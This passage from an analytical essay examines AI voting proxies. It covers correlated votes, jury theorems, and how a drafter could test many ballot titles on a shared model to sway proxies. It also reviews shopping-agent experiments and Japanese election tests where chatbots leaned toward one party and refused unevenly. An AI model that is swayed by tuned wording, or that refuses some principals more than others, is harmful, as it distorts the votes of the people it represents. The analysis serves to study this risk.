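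The critic is right about averages. But a shared model probably makes the average effect larger, because fewer reactions cancel than among human voters, some of whom resent a slanted title and move the other way. In the toy model, the push on proxy $i$ can be split into two parts:

$$b_i = c + d_i$$

The common component $c$ is the same for every proxy. The individual component $d_i$ differs from proxy to proxy and averages zero. The common component survives in the total, while the individual component largely cancels. (The cancelling is imperfect. If most proxies lean slightly towards no, random pushes carry more of them over the line to yes than back.)

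One model applying the same inference rule to a ballot text for every voter should produce a larger shared effect on votes than a million people reading the text for themselves. In Macmillan-Scott and colleagues' experiments on contested terms, nearly all the free-text reversals went towards the side whose terms the question used. However, those models had no profiles of the people they represented, and with profiles the same word could move votes in opposite directions. For example, "fee" may put off a principal who dislikes taxes and attract one who thinks large farms should pay for their water.

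Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks*, measured how little cancels when every copy receives the same input. They asked ten models for rough estimates of physical and demographic quantities, then averaged the answers of up to 30 copies of each model. If the copies share a bias $B$ on a question and their answers otherwise vary around it with variance $\sigma^2$, the expected squared error of the average is

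$$B^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{N}$$

Adding copies reduces only the error that differs between them. The bias they share accounted for about 87 percent of the squared error, and going from one copy to 30 raised the share of estimates within a factor of ten of the truth only from 31.6 to 33.4 percent. Real profiles would add variety that these copies lacked, so for proxies these figures are closer to an upper limit on the effect of shared bias than to a forecast.

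When voters share a model, the drafter also needs only one search to find an effective wording for all of them, and can measure its effect before election day. Pollsters can test a title on people too, but weeks of campaigning may change those people's views before they vote. A proxy will apply the same rule it applied in the drafter's test, provided that its developer has not updated the model and its software supplies similar information.

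### How much more the total can vary

To anyone who does not know how the model will react to the title, sharing a model makes the result harder to predict. Suppose each of $N$ proxies votes yes with probability $p$, and the votes of any two proxies have correlation $r$. A single vote has variance $p(1-p)$, and each pair of votes adds a covariance of $r\,p(1-p)$. Summing over all the votes and pairs gives the variance of the yes share:

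$$\operatorname{Var} = p(1-p)\left[r + \frac{1-r}{N}\right]$$

*Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses an equivalent formula to explain why a majority of AI agents can be confidently wrong.

With $p$ at 0.5 and 240,000 proxies, the standard deviation is 0.1 percentage points if the votes are independent. With a correlation of only 0.05, it is 11 points. The second term in the brackets vanishes as proxies are added, but the first stays the same however many there are. For this purpose, $N$ correlated votes are worth

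$$\frac{N}{1+(N-1)r}$$

independent ones, and this number can never exceed $1/r$. With a correlation of 0.05, the yes share among 240,000 proxies varies as much as it would among 20 independent voters. *Odds Law* (2026) gives a similar example, in which a thousand voters with a correlation of 0.1 are worth about ten.

It may seem odd to describe the effect of a title as a shift in the average and then as a correlation. The two descriptions apply at different times. Once the title is fixed and the model's reaction to it is known, the effect is a shift. Before then, the reaction is uncertain and common to all the proxies, so it appears as correlation. Fortuna and Bertalanič show the relationship for copies of a model answering many questions. Given a question, the copies answer independently, but they tend to succeed on the same questions and fail on the same ones. For a model's yes share across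 different wordings, the same reasoning gives

$$r = \frac{\text{variance of the yes share across wordings}}{p(1-p)}$$

The four imagined wordings of a housing measure had effects of +6, +2, −3 and −5 points. The standard deviation of these effects is 4.3 points, so if the average yes share is 50 percent, $r$ is about 0.007. A correlation this small would be hard to notice when comparing individual votes, yet the yes share differs by up to 11 points between wordings.

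In the toy model, the correlation between votes, $r$, depends on how much the profiles vary. Suppose the pushes from different titles average zero with a standard deviation of 0.3, and the proxies split evenly under a neutral title. Then $r$ is about 0.05 when the profiles have a spread of 1, and about 0.40 when the spread is 0.25.

No study appears to have measured $r$ for proxies with real profiles. Without profiles, copies of the same model are very highly correlated. Fortuna and Bertalanič found correlations between 0.53 and 0.97 across their models and tasks, with a mean of 0.78. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, collected 174,384 votes from 28 models on tasks such as checking facts and reviewing code. For repeated samples of the same model, they found a median correlation of 1.00 and a mean of 0.84, though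 they measured the correlation between underlying leans, which is usually higher than the correlation between votes. Every copy in these studies received the same prompt, and part of the correlation arose because some questions were harder than others, so it would be wrong to use 0.78 in the variance formula for a ballot. However, a much lower value would still produce large swings.

Making each copy more random is a poor substitute for different voters. When Fortuna and Bertalanič increased the randomness of one model's answers, the correlation between copies fell, but the accuracy of the group's most common answer did not change.

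### The jury theorem with correlated votes

Much of this mathematics comes from work on juries. In 1785 the French philosopher Condorcet argued that if each juror is more likely to be right than wrong, and jurors err independently, then a majority is more reliable than any one juror and becomes almost certain to be right as the jury grows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Jury Theorems* (2021) points out that people who never influence one another can still make the same mistakes because they share evidence, concepts or circumstances. If many voters' proxies used the same model and read the same ballot title, this would be an unusually strong common cause of such mistakes.

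Later research examined how much correlation between votes the theorem can tolerate. Boland, Proschan and Tong (1989) introduced two models of dependent voting in *Modelling dependence in simple and indirect majority systems*. Kaniovski (2008) explains in *Aggregation of Correlated Votes and Condorcet’s Jury Theorem* that the dependence in their models comes from an opinion leader or from an outside factor such as the quality of the evidence. Kaniovski also describes a 1992 result by Krishna Ladha that the theorem is sure to hold if the average correlation stays within an upper limit, which is lower for larger juries.

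*Epistemic democracy with correlated voters* (Pivato, 2017) gives a more optimistic result for large electorates. A suitable voting rule still converges on the right answer if the average covariance between voters becomes small as the population grows. This condition is plausible when voters influence mainly their friends and neighbours. It fails when one model keeps a fixed fraction of the votes, because the share of voter pairs that use the same model then stays the same as the population grows. If the model has 24 percent of the votes, that share is about 6 percent. Pivato's condition guarantees a good result but may not be necessary for one, so an electorate that fails to meet it may still choose well.

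Li and Hai calculate what is left of the jury theorem under constant correlation. Their model has the same structure as the toy model above: each agent's judgment combines a shared factor with an individual one, and the agent approves or rejects according to a threshold. If one agent is right with probability $p$, above one half, and the underlying correlation is $\rho$, then even an infinitely large majority is wrong with probability

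$$\Phi\left(-\frac{\Phi^{-1}(p)}{\sqrt{\rho}}\right)$$

If each agent is right 80 percent of the time and their errors are independent, the majority vote of a very large group is almost never wrong. If their errors have a correlation of 0.84, the mean that Li and Hai found for repeated samples of one model, the majority is wrong 18 percent of the time, barely better than the 20 percent for a single agent.

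Even this may be too favourable when somebody chooses the wording. Jury theorems treat misleading circumstances as a matter of chance. A witness may lie convincingly, but most witnesses don't. The most realistic theorem in the Stanford entry assumes that voters face helpful circumstances at least as often as equally misleading ones. But a drafter who tries twenty titles and finds one that misleads the model will file that one, so a title that would arise by chance one time in twenty appears on the ballot every time. The risk then depends on how likely it is that such a wording exists and the drafter can find it.

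According to *Odds Law*, shared causes permanently limit a majority's reliability only if they can sometimes push the whole group below an even chance of being right. Otherwise, correlation slows the majority's approach to the right answer but doesn't prevent it. Similarly, a shared influence on votes can change a ballot measure's outcome only if it is large enough to move the yes vote across 50%.

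The comparison with juries is limited because a defendant is either guilty or not, while principals disagree about groundwater. A proxy that votes no for one principal may be as faithful as a proxy that votes yes for another. The variance formula still applies, since it does not depend on correctness. Claims about reliability apply only if "right" is redefined as something like "the result if every proxy had voted as its principal would have". Kaniovski also describes a family of distributions for which correlation has no effect on how often the majority is right, so $r$ alone does not determine the chance that a measure passes. That chance also depends on whether the swings are frequent and moderate or rare and enormous.

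*Are good leaders truly good?* (2023) argues that the jury theorem can fail when voters draw on a reliable opinion leader, because the leader makes their beliefs correlated. A proxy model could have the same problem. The better it predicts votes on ordinary questions, the more people have reason to choose it, and the more votes depend on how it responds to an unusual question.

### What the drafter gains

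The drafter's expected gain from a chosen wording is

$$\text{Payoff} = V\,(P_1 - P_0) - C$$

where $V$ is the value of winning to the drafter, $P_0$ is the chance of winning with an ordinary wording, $P_1$ is the chance with the chosen wording, and $C$ is the cost of finding it. Suppose passing the groundwater measure is worth $10 million to a company that makes well meters. Raising its chance from 31 to 54 percent is then worth about $2.3 million. If the search costs $20,000, nearly all of that is profit.

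The search cost does not grow with the number of voters, unlike the cost of persuading voters one by one. If changing one vote by canvassing costs $50, the 12,000 votes in the example cost $600,000. In an electorate ten times as large, the same shift of 1.2 points would require 120,000 votes and $6 million, while the search would still cost $20,000. Larger electorates also usually decide more valuable questions, so the gap between what a wording is worth and what it costs should widen. These dollar figures are invented.

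This comparison overstates what is new about proxies. Even without them, a slanted title takes no more effort to write for ten million readers than for a thousand, and a poll testing it doesn't need a much larger sample for a state than for a city. A shared model adds to this advantage by making the common component of the wording effect larger and letting the drafter measure it more exactly.

Testing a title helps the drafter even when it doesn't change the expected shift. Suppose the drafter expects a title to gain 5 points among the proxies but has not tested it, so the model's yes share still has the standard deviation of 11 points from the earlier example. This adds 2.7 points of uncertainty to the total, which combines with the original 2 points to give 3.3. The same expected shift then raises the chance of winning from 38 to 52 percent, a gain of 14 points, compared with 23 for the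 tested title.

The payoff depends heavily on the model's fraction of the votes. The table keeps the example's other assumptions: a million voters, 40 percent of them using proxies, a net wording effect of 5 percent, and an expected yes share of 49 percent with a standard deviation of 2 points.

| Model share | Votes cast by the model | Rise in total yes share (points) | Chance of passing | Value of the gain if winning is worth $10 million |
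|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10% | 40,000 | 0.2 | 34% | $0.4 million |
| 30% | 120,000 | 0.6 | 42% | $1.1 million |
| 60% | 240,000 | 1.2 | 54% | $2.3 million |
| 90% | 360,000 | 1.8 | 66% | $3.5 million |

The shift in points depends on the model's fraction of all votes, so it would be the same in an electorate of ten million. A larger electorate makes the size of the shift more predictable. Among 100 independent proxies, chance alone gives the yes share a standard deviation of 5 points, as large as the wording effect. Among 240,000, the standard deviation is a tenth of a point, so a drafter who knows the common component can predict the shift almost exactly.

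### Where the growth stops

Wording is less likely to change the result when the expected margin is wide. If forecasters expect 45 percent yes instead of 49, the same 1.2-point shift raises the chance of passing from 0.6 to 2.9 percent. At 40 percent, the chance is close to zero with either title. Manipulated wording is therefore mainly a threat to close votes, where it is also harder to detect because a narrow win for either side is unsurprising.

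Bunching also protects a result if the model's default is far from the threshold. With a mean lean of −1 and a spread of 0.25, a push of 0.3 changes fewer than 3 votes in 1,000. With a spread of 1, the same push raises the yes share by 8 points. Profiles with no information on a question therefore make proxies easy to move when the model's default is close to the threshold, and very hard to move when it is far away.

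Making the push larger eventually changes few additional votes. In the bunched case from the start of the section, the first push of 0.3 took the yes share from 21 to 66 percent. A second would take it to 95 percent, and a third would add only about 5 points, because few proxies would still be voting no.

The shift is limited today because hardly anyone votes by proxy. About 3 percent of American adults wanted a chatbot's suggestions on whom to vote for in 2026. If proxies cast 3 percent of votes and one model cast 60 percent of the proxy votes, a net wording effect of 5 percent would move the total by 0.09 points and raise the chance of passing from 31 to 32 percent. For a drafter who values winning at $10 million, that gain is worth about $160,000, eight times the assumed cost of the search.

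## How a drafter could find an effective wording, and what limits this

A drafter can test how a shared model will vote on a ballot title. Companies sell access to most popular models, so the drafter can invent some voters, give the model each voter's profile with each candidate title, and count the yes votes. Inventing the voters is easy because a language model can write the profiles, as GPT-4o did for the 100 imaginary Americans used by Fulay and colleagues. A test takes minutes and uses the same model that will later cast the votes.

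### The best of many wordings

The sponsors of the imagined housing measure gained six points by choosing the best of four titles whose effects averaged zero. The expected gain from such a choice depends on how much the effects vary and how many titles the drafter tries. If the effects follow a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$, the expected effect of the best of $n$ titles is

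$$E_n = \sigma \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} x \, n\,\varphi(x)\,\Phi(x)^{n-1}\,dx$$

where $\varphi$ is the height of the standard normal curve and $\Phi$, as before, the fraction of it below a given point. The expression $n\,\varphi(x)\,\Phi(x)^{n-1}$ is the probability density of one title landing at $x$ while the other $n-1$ land below it.

The table uses a standard deviation of 3 points. The last column allows for error in the test, assuming the drafter tries each title on a fresh set of 100 profiles.

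| Titles tried | Expected effect of the best, with exact tests (points) | Expected effect of the apparent best, with 100 profiles per title (points) |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.7 | 0.9 |
| 10 | 4.6 | 2.4 |
| 100 | 7.5 | 3.9 |
| 1,000 | 9.7 | 5.0 |
| 10,000 | 11.6 | 5.9 |

In the groundwater example, one model cast 24 percent of all votes. A wording that raised the yes share of those votes by 7.5 points would therefore raise the total yes share by 1.8 points. This would increase the measure's chance of passing from 31 to about 66 percent.

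Each additional title adds less. The first ten titles add 4.6 points, the next 90 add 2.9, and the next 900 add only 2.2. The drafter would probably run out of different, accurate titles well before reaching 1,000. Many titles would also be variations on one idea, with similar effects. If the effects of any two titles have a correlation of 0.5, the best of 100 adds 5.3 points instead of 7.5.

Test error matters because the title that does best in a test is often partly lucky. With 100 profiles and an evenly divided vote, the measured yes share has a standard error $\tau$ of 5 points. The expected true effect of the apparent winner is then

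$$E_n \cdot \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + \tau^2}}$$

The best of 100 titles would appear to gain almost 15 points in the test but would gain only 3.9 in the vote. With 1,000 profiles per title, the gain in the vote would rise to 6.7 points. Using the same profiles for every title also helps, because the titles then share much of the error. Testing 100 titles on 1,000 profiles takes 100,000 runs of the model, fewer than the 113,472 trials in one academic study, *A Cue's Hidden Price* (Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo, 2026).

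The standard deviation of 3 points and the normal curve are both assumptions. The results scale with the standard deviation, and the best of 100 titles depends on the tail of the distribution, where the normal curve is least certain. If a few titles have very large effects and most have none, a long search would find a larger effect than the table shows.

### What sellers gain from AI shoppers

The closest measured case comes from online shopping. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock shop called ACES, where an AI agent looks at eight products and buys one. They recorded how often Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose each product in 200 trials per product category. They then showed a second AI system the page and the sales figures, asked it to improve one product's description without inventing features, and repeated the 200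 trials with the new description and the same product positions.

This single round of edits raised the product's share of purchases by an average of 2.7 percentage points with Claude, 4.8 with Gemini and 5.6 with GPT-4.1. The change was not statistically significant in 75 percent of the combinations of category and model, although 200 trials could easily miss a real effect of five points. The significant gains ranged from 9 points to almost 24 and made up about nine tenths of the total gain if every category counts equally.

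Nobody in this experiment tried several descriptions and kept the best. If each attempt had an independent one-in-four chance of a large gain, ten attempts would almost always produce at least one. But the chances may not be independent, because some products may have been easy to promote and others nearly impossible, as a badly drafted measure might be.

The shopping task also differs from a ballot because the agents had to choose one of eight products for a "typical person", with no profile and often no strong reason to prefer any of them, whereas a proxy votes yes or no for a particular principal.

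The experiment also showed that such effects vary from model to model. All three models preferred products in the top row, but GPT-4.1 strongly favoured the first column, Claude the middle two, and Gemini the third and fourth. Telling the models to ignore position did not substantially reduce the effect. When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the model's preference moved from the bottom row to the top.

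Later work found much larger effects in choices between two nearly equal options. In *Advertising to Agents* (Wang, 2026), two small OpenAI models, GPT-5.4-nano and GPT-5.4-mini, chose between pairs of software tools. Adding four kinds of uncheckable praise to a tool's description raised its selection rate by 44 and 43 points. When the descriptions were identical, both models chose the first tool listed about 72 points more often than the second, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 favoured the second. A warning that some tools came from commercial partners changed the choices of only one model in five.

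The same experiments suggest when wording stops mattering. Neither small model ever chose a tool that didn't cover the region or language the task needed, whether or not the tool was praised. But when a tool's numerical limit was too small for the task, praise raised nano's rate of choosing it from 16 to 51 percent. Some of these failures involved comparing different units, such as a five-minute job with a ten-second limit. Similarly, a ballot title could influence the proxy's vote more on groundwater than on taxes, where the Californian's record is clear.

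Buecheler and colleagues measured how strongly sales claims sway a model's choices. They put two matched products side by side, added a claim to one, and raised its price until the model chose it only half the time. For six versions of these claims, the price increase needed to offset them ranged from 1.6 to 21.4 percent. Counting choices at equal prices would have made the six look about equally strong, because each won at least 95 percent of the time. The best claim also differed between models.

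In the toy model of the previous section, raising the price measures the push $b$ directly, while counting votes shows only how many proxies the push moves over the threshold. If every invented profile already leans slightly towards yes, several titles may win nearly all the votes, and the count will not distinguish them. On real profiles that lean towards no, one of those titles might still win and another might fail. A drafter therefore needs test profiles that lean in the same direction as the real ones, and about as far.

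### Three systems and two advisers

In *I Built Myself an AI Delegate—And Then I Broke It*, Hall imagines shareholder voting five years from now, with three systems casting 80 percent of proxy votes: JPMorgan's Proxy IQ, one from BlackRock, and one from a startup. An activist who wants a proposal to pass, or a company that wants it to fail, would work out which phrases each system responds to and write for those three systems instead of lobbying millions of shareholders. The 80 percent figure is hypothetical, but shareholder voting has been similarly concentrated for decades because of the proxy advisers ISS and Glass Lewis.

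According to A&O Shearman's *Proxy Advisory Firms Under Siege* (2026), the Justice Department withdrew an old antitrust comfort letter to ISS in August 2026, citing the two firms' combined market share of more than 90 percent as a competition concern. Hall's other figure, a 20-point swing from an ISS recommendation, is harder to check. A bad proposal may lose votes and the adviser's support for the same reasons, so simply comparing votes on proposals ISS supported and opposed could greatly overstate its influence.

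Malenko and Shen (2018), in a letter to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, describe a way around this problem that they had published two years earlier. In 2010 and 2011, ISS examined a company's executive pay more closely if its shareholder returns fell below the industry median over both one and three years. Companies just below the cutoff closely resembled those just above it, but ISS opposed the pay plans of 25 percent of those below and 10 percent of those above. Malenko and Shen used the drop in shareholder support at the cutoff to estimate that a negative recommendation reduced support for a pay plan by 25 percentage points. Earlier estimates ranged from 5.7 to 25 points.

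A twenty-point shift is therefore plausible, at least for votes on pay. The estimate comes from two years of data on companies near one cutoff, and Malenko and Shen are cautious about extending it to other proposals.

Proxy advisers' influence is also uneven. *Why all the Fuss about Proxy Advisors* (Lux, Choe and Terry, 2026) reviews research showing that 114 institutions with $5 trillion in assets voted with one of the two advisers at least 99.5 percent of the time in 2020. About 95 percent of ballot items are routine, so an institution could reach 99.5 percent while rejecting the advice on a tenth of the contentious ones. The largest fund managers, which employ their own analysts, often depart from ISS's advice. Malenko and Shen likewise found more influence at companies whose shareholders had less reason to do their own research. A voter who uses an AI proxy to avoid reading the ballot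 is in a similar position to those shareholders.

Companies already adapt their proposals to these advisers. ISS uses a published "scorecard" to rate plans that pay employees in shares, which the law firm Gibson Dunn described when ISS proposed it for the 2015 season. On its *Compensation Solutions* page, ISS-Corporate offers to evaluate a company's plan with the same method before shareholders vote. Lux and colleagues recount how ISS recommended against a share plan at Axcelis, a chip-equipment maker, and then offered to help the company model alternatives. Testing a plan this way is close to what a drafter would do with a model, except that the company has to pay the adviser's sister business for the test.

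The main difference is that a company usually has to ask for fewer shares or offer different terms to improve its score, which may benefit shareholders, whereas a drafter who tests ballot titles changes only the measure's description. Wording is also easier to manipulate than share returns, since anyone can change a sentence. Malenko and Shen looked for signs that companies had manipulated their returns to land on the favourable side of the cutoff for pay reviews and found none, probably because no company controls both its own share price and its competitors'.

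Glass Lewis plans to replace its single benchmark policy from September 2027 with four perspectives that reflect different investor philosophies, according to Gunderson Dettmer's *Glass Lewis Invites Comment On Proposed ‘Four Perspectives’ Proxy Voting Research Model* (2026). Most of its clients already use custom or specialised policies, so the benchmark determines fewer votes than the firm's market share would suggest.

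### Officials, opponents and exposure

In public elections, the people who want a measure to pass often don't write its title. In California, sponsors write an initiative's text, but the attorney general writes the title and summary, which by law must be impartial. Voters can challenge the wording in court before the state prints it, but they must give clear and convincing proof that it is false, misleading or otherwise unlawful. Courts do sometimes order changes, as the disputed language of Propositions 22 and 23 shows.

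Having officials draft the ballot wording shifts as much of the risk as it removes. The attorney general is an elected politician and may favour one result. Sponsors also still control the measure's text, including any statement of its purpose, and a conscientious proxy will read the full text. In Colorado, where a state board sets the titles, sponsors often file several versions of a measure and then decide which to pursue, which is already a small best-of-many search over titles written by officials.

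A court or official who reviews titles may block the most effective wordings if they can recognise them. Suppose a drafter has 100 candidate titles whose effects on the vote have a standard deviation of 3 points. If reviewers would reject 90 of them for reasons unrelated to their effect on the model, the best remaining title would still shift the vote by 4.6 points. Rejecting only the ten most effective titles would reduce that shift further, to 3.7 points. But reviewers ask whether a title would mislead a person, so they could easily approve one with a harmless-looking word that moves a model.

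Wang's experiments offer some support for neutral drafting. When the weaker tool's description included praise, nano chose the tool that could do the job in 49 percent of trials. This rose to 84 percent with plain prose without praise, and to 88 percent when a form with separate fields also replaced the prose. If ballots work similarly, removing promotional language should help a good deal even if officials keep the rest of the format.

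Opponents can answer a slanted text. California's voter guide prints arguments for and against each statewide measure, so a proxy that reads both sides will see the opponents' case in their own words. Opponents can also test their wording. If each side submits the best of 100 texts and the effects add, neither side gains on average, and the difference between them has a standard deviation of only 1.8 points. If the opponents try ten texts and the sponsors try 100, the sponsors keep an advantage of 2.9 points. Many local measures attract no opposing argument, and in those cases the sponsors would keep the full gain from their wording.

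The risk of exposure is a weaker deterrent. A consultant may reveal the testing, or a newspaper may run the published title and some plain alternatives through the same model and find that the published one does suspiciously well. But a title could beat 99 of 100 alternatives by chance, and one such title among dozens of measures would not be surprising. Testing a title on a model is also probably no more scandalous than testing it in a poll. ISS-Corporate, for example, advertises its modelling on its website.

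### Updates and private profiles

Sponsors of a California initiative must settle its text before they collect signatures, often about a year before the vote. AI companies replace their models more often than that, so voters may be using a newer model than the one the drafter tested. If a title's effect on the new model has a correlation of 0.5 with its effect on the old one, and the average and spread of effects stay the same, the drafter keeps half the expected gain. An effect can even reverse, as one did with the update to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Similarly, ISS dropped its cutoff rule in 2012, and Malenko and Shen found no gap in shareholder support at the old cutoff that year.

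This protection is weaker for text that sponsors can finish late, such as their argument in the voter guide. It disappears if proxy providers keep one model version through the election to make their systems predictable, which would otherwise be a sensible policy.

The drafter doesn't know what the real profiles contain either. If a third of voters have left an instruction that settles the question, such as "vote no on every new fee", an effect of 7.5 points among invented profiles without that instruction falls to 5 points among the real voters. However, keeping profiles private gives little protection on a question like groundwater, where invented profiles that contain nothing relevant would resemble the real ones fairly well. The provider's private instructions to the model also hinder the drafter little, since the drafter can sign up as a customer.

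These losses multiply. Suppose reviewers would accept only ten of the drafter's titles, the drafter tests each on 1,000 profiles, an update halves the effect, and a third of principals have left a decisive instruction. The expected wording effect is then about 1.4 points. In the groundwater example, this raises the chance of passing from 31 to 37 percent, which is worth about $600,000 to a drafter who values winning at $10 million. Even a search this limited would be worth more than its assumed cost of $20,000.

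### Choosing the question itself

A drafter who cannot change the wording may still be able to choose what people vote on. In *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (1978), the economist Thomas Romer and the political scientist Howard Rosenthal analysed votes in which only one actor, the setter, can make a proposal. Voters can only accept or reject it, and if they reject it, a fallback takes effect.

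Suppose a water agency wants the highest fee it can get, while the voter in the middle would like $20 per unit of water and dislikes a fee that is too high as much as one that is equally far below. With no fee as the fallback, this voter will accept anything up to $40, because $39 is slightly closer to $20 than zero is. If the ideal fee is $m$ and the fallback is $q$, with $q$ below $m$, the setter can get almost

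$$2m - q$$

With a fallback of $10, the limit drops to $30. The agency gains by choosing the number, and no slanted title is involved.

In practice, a setter can misjudge the voters and lose. A shared model would make this less likely, because the agency could test different fees on the model to find the highest one that most proxies would still accept.

A drafter can also influence the result by ordering votes or bundling proposals. If majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, whoever sets the order of the head-to-head votes decides which option wins. An unpopular well fee may pass if it is bundled with a popular drinking-water bond, which is one reason California limits each initiative to a single subject.

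In *Manipulating Elections by Selecting Issues* (2019), Lu, Zhang and colleagues studied a party that chooses which issues to emphasise so that its candidate wins. Finding the best selection is computationally hard in general, but manageable in several cases where each issue has only two positions. This difficulty offers limited protection, because a manipulator needs only a selection that is good enough. Comparing several wordings of the same question would not reveal this kind of manipulation. Every version of the water agency's measure, for example, would still offer a choice between $39 and nothing.

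## What happened when different chatbots advised voters in real elections

If two models respond independently, a drafter who tunes a ballot title to one gains nothing from voters whose proxies run on the other. Researchers and a regulator have tested popular chatbots as voting advisers around elections in Japan, the Netherlands, Denmark and Germany. Their results suggest that models from different companies can lean the same way, although nobody in these cases tried to make them.

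### Japan: five models and one small party

Japan's prime minister called a snap election for February 2026 only four days before the 13-day campaign began, which left voters little time to compare eleven parties. In *Why Do AI Models Tell Left-Wing Voters to Support the Communist Party?*, Miyazaki and Hall (2026) asked five models with web search which party to support during the campaign's last week. (Hall is the political scientist who tested his own delegate.) Each request described a man or woman in an urban or rural part of one of eleven regions. Requests outside the control group also gave the voter's opinion on one of twelve issues and called it the policy that mattered most to them.

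The paper's 36,300 voter profiles are repeated runs of 1,100 distinct ones, since most of the models answered each profile on seven days. Its five models include only four distinct ones, because two are the same version of xAI's Grok, one of which could search posts on X as well as the web. The others were Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and two OpenAI models, GPT-5 Mini and the older GPT-4o Mini.

When given no opinion to go by, no model recommended the Communist Party in more than 7 percent of its answers. GPT-4o Mini and both versions of Grok recommended the governing conservative Liberal Democratic Party (LDP) 41 to 50 percent of the time. GPT-5 Mini and Gemini declined to name a party more than half the time.

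A single left-leaning opinion raised the chance of a model recommending the Communist party by an average of 29 percentage points over the twelve issues for GPT-4o Mini, and by 48 to 60 points for the other models. In Free Systems' *AI Is A Shitty Political Advisor*, Hall puts the party's share of lower-house seats at roughly 0.9 percent.

The table shows how many percentage points a left-leaning opinion on eight of the issues moved each model towards the Communists, compared with a voter who gave no opinion.

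| Left-leaning opinion | GPT-4o Mini | GPT-5 Mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Grok 4.1 Fast | Grok 4.1 Fast with X |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Ban corporate donations | 34 | 85 | 88 | 98 | 100 |
| Be cautious about an espionage law | 57 | 67 | 85 | 91 | 92 |
| Don't raise defence spending | 58 | 66 | 70 | 74 | 87 |
| Keep the constitution as it is | 54 | 66 | 37 | 97 | 98 |
| Move away from nuclear power | 75 | 28 | 32 | 91 | 67 |
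| Cooperate with China | 1 | 60 | 42 | 0 | 1 |
| Cut the consumption tax on food | 5 | −7 | 6 | −2 | 0 |
| Accept more foreign workers | 1 | −7 | 6 | −1 | 0 |

On every issue where the Communists take a left-leaning position, at least one other party takes the same one, most often the Social Democrats and frequently Reiwa. A model that simply matched positions would have faced a tie, but on the first four issues all of the models tended to favor the Communists. When a newspaper asked the parties about closer relations with China, the Social Democrats agreed and the Communists answered "neither", yet GPT-5 Mini and Gemini recommended the Communists to many voters who wanted closer relations.

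The foreign-worker result may be due to how the opinion was worded. The left-leaning opinion, which reads like a business lobby's, said that companies were going bankrupt for lack of labour and that Japan should accept more foreign workers to maintain its economy. It moved GPT-5 Mini 72 points towards the LDP, even though the LDP had taken no side and the Communists leaned towards accepting more. On permanent residency, the left-leaning opinion reads more like a civil-rights group's. It mentioned discrimination and diversity, and it moved the same model 77 points towards the Communists. Miyazaki and Hall acknowledge that the wording of the opinions shapes the recommendations, but they tested only one wording of each, so the difference could also come from the issues themselves.

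GPT-5 Mini also refused unevenly, declining to name a party for 38 percent of voters who wanted fewer foreign workers, compared with 16 percent of left-leaning voters overall. If it had been voting for these people, it would have failed to cast a larger share of the first group's votes.

In March, Miyazaki and Hall gave 100 profiles to each of four stronger models: Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, Grok 4.20 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. With web search on, left-leaning opinions raised the Communist Party's share of recommendations by 39 to 60 points. The election was already over, so the models could have read about the result, but the party ended up with so few seats that the result is unlikely to explain why they recommended it.

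### Open party pages and blocked newspapers

Miyazaki and Hall attribute the pattern to which sources the models can access. The Communist Party publishes its newspaper, *Akahata*, on a website open to everyone, while Japan's commercial newspapers have been putting up barriers to the crawlers that AI companies use to collect text. The newspapers' trade association asked AI companies in 2025 to respect these barriers, and the newspapers Asahi and Nikkei have sued the AI search company Perplexity. A model that searches for election news may therefore find plenty of party material and less independent reporting.

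Finally, a model may mistake a party's public relations for news. In a separate test, four models labelled 30 web addresses as news or public relations, 100 times with search on and 100 times with it off. They nearly always labelled newspapers and broadcasters as news, but they also labelled some party pages as news in almost every run. A model that mistakes a party's account for journalism could give it too much weight. Because every company's model searches the same web, several models could make the same mistake.

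The evidence for this chain is uneven. GPT-5 Mini fits it best, since party websites, mainly the Communists', were the leading type of source in 42 percent of its answers. But both versions of Grok moved furthest towards the Communists while citing national newspapers more than any other type of source, and they cited Nikkei more than the Communist site. Newspapers had evidently not blocked Grok, and the paper describes a broad blockade as something that could still happen. Gemini included links in only 0.1 percent of its answers, so its citations are almost no evidence of which sources it used.

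The labelling test has a similar gap. Miyazaki and Hall concede that calling *Akahata* news is not clearly an error, because it looks and reads like a newspaper. They also did not test whether models that call it news recommend the party more often.

The most useful check was to switch web search off. Most of the shift towards the Communists remained in five of eight models, which suggests that live search was not the main cause in those models. Left-leaning opinions raised the Communist share by 56 points with search and 60 without it for GPT-5.4, by 43 and 42 points for Claude Opus 4.6, and by 46 and 40 points for Grok 4.20. The effect also persisted in GPT-4o Mini and Grok 4.1 Fast, but weakened substantially in GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 96 of 100 requests without search, which left too few answers to compare.

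Live search therefore seems to matter for two of the models and to be unnecessary for the other five. An open website could still have influenced those five through their training text, which companies also collect from the web. But the Communist Party is more than a century old, and the models may name it because so much writing about the Japanese left mentions it. Removing the party's pages from the search results, or from the training text of a small model, would help separate these explanations. *Voters Increasingly Use AI as Political Advisor*, from Stanford's Shorenstein APARC, attributes the results to which sources models can access. The evidence doesn't support so firm a claim, and the paper's own supplement suggests that the pattern reflects "a structural feature of these models".

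Adding X to Grok's sources changed no party's overall share by more than 2 points, but the changes on single issues were much larger. The pull towards the Communists fell from 91 to 67 points for an anti-nuclear opinion and rose from 28 to 46 for support for separate surnames in marriage. These changes largely cancelled out in the total. A ballot measure usually concerns one issue, so such changes would cancel out less.

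### Two Dutch tests and a Danish one

A week before the Dutch parliamentary election of October 2025, the country's data protection authority warned voters not to rely on chatbots for voting advice. *Fact check*, by Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien, describes the authority's test of ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Le Chat, from the French company Mistral. The authority wrote 200 typical voter profiles for each party in parliament and asked the chatbots for advice based on them. It compared the answers with those of StemWijzer and Kieskompas, two established online voting aids that match voters with parties using about 30 questions.

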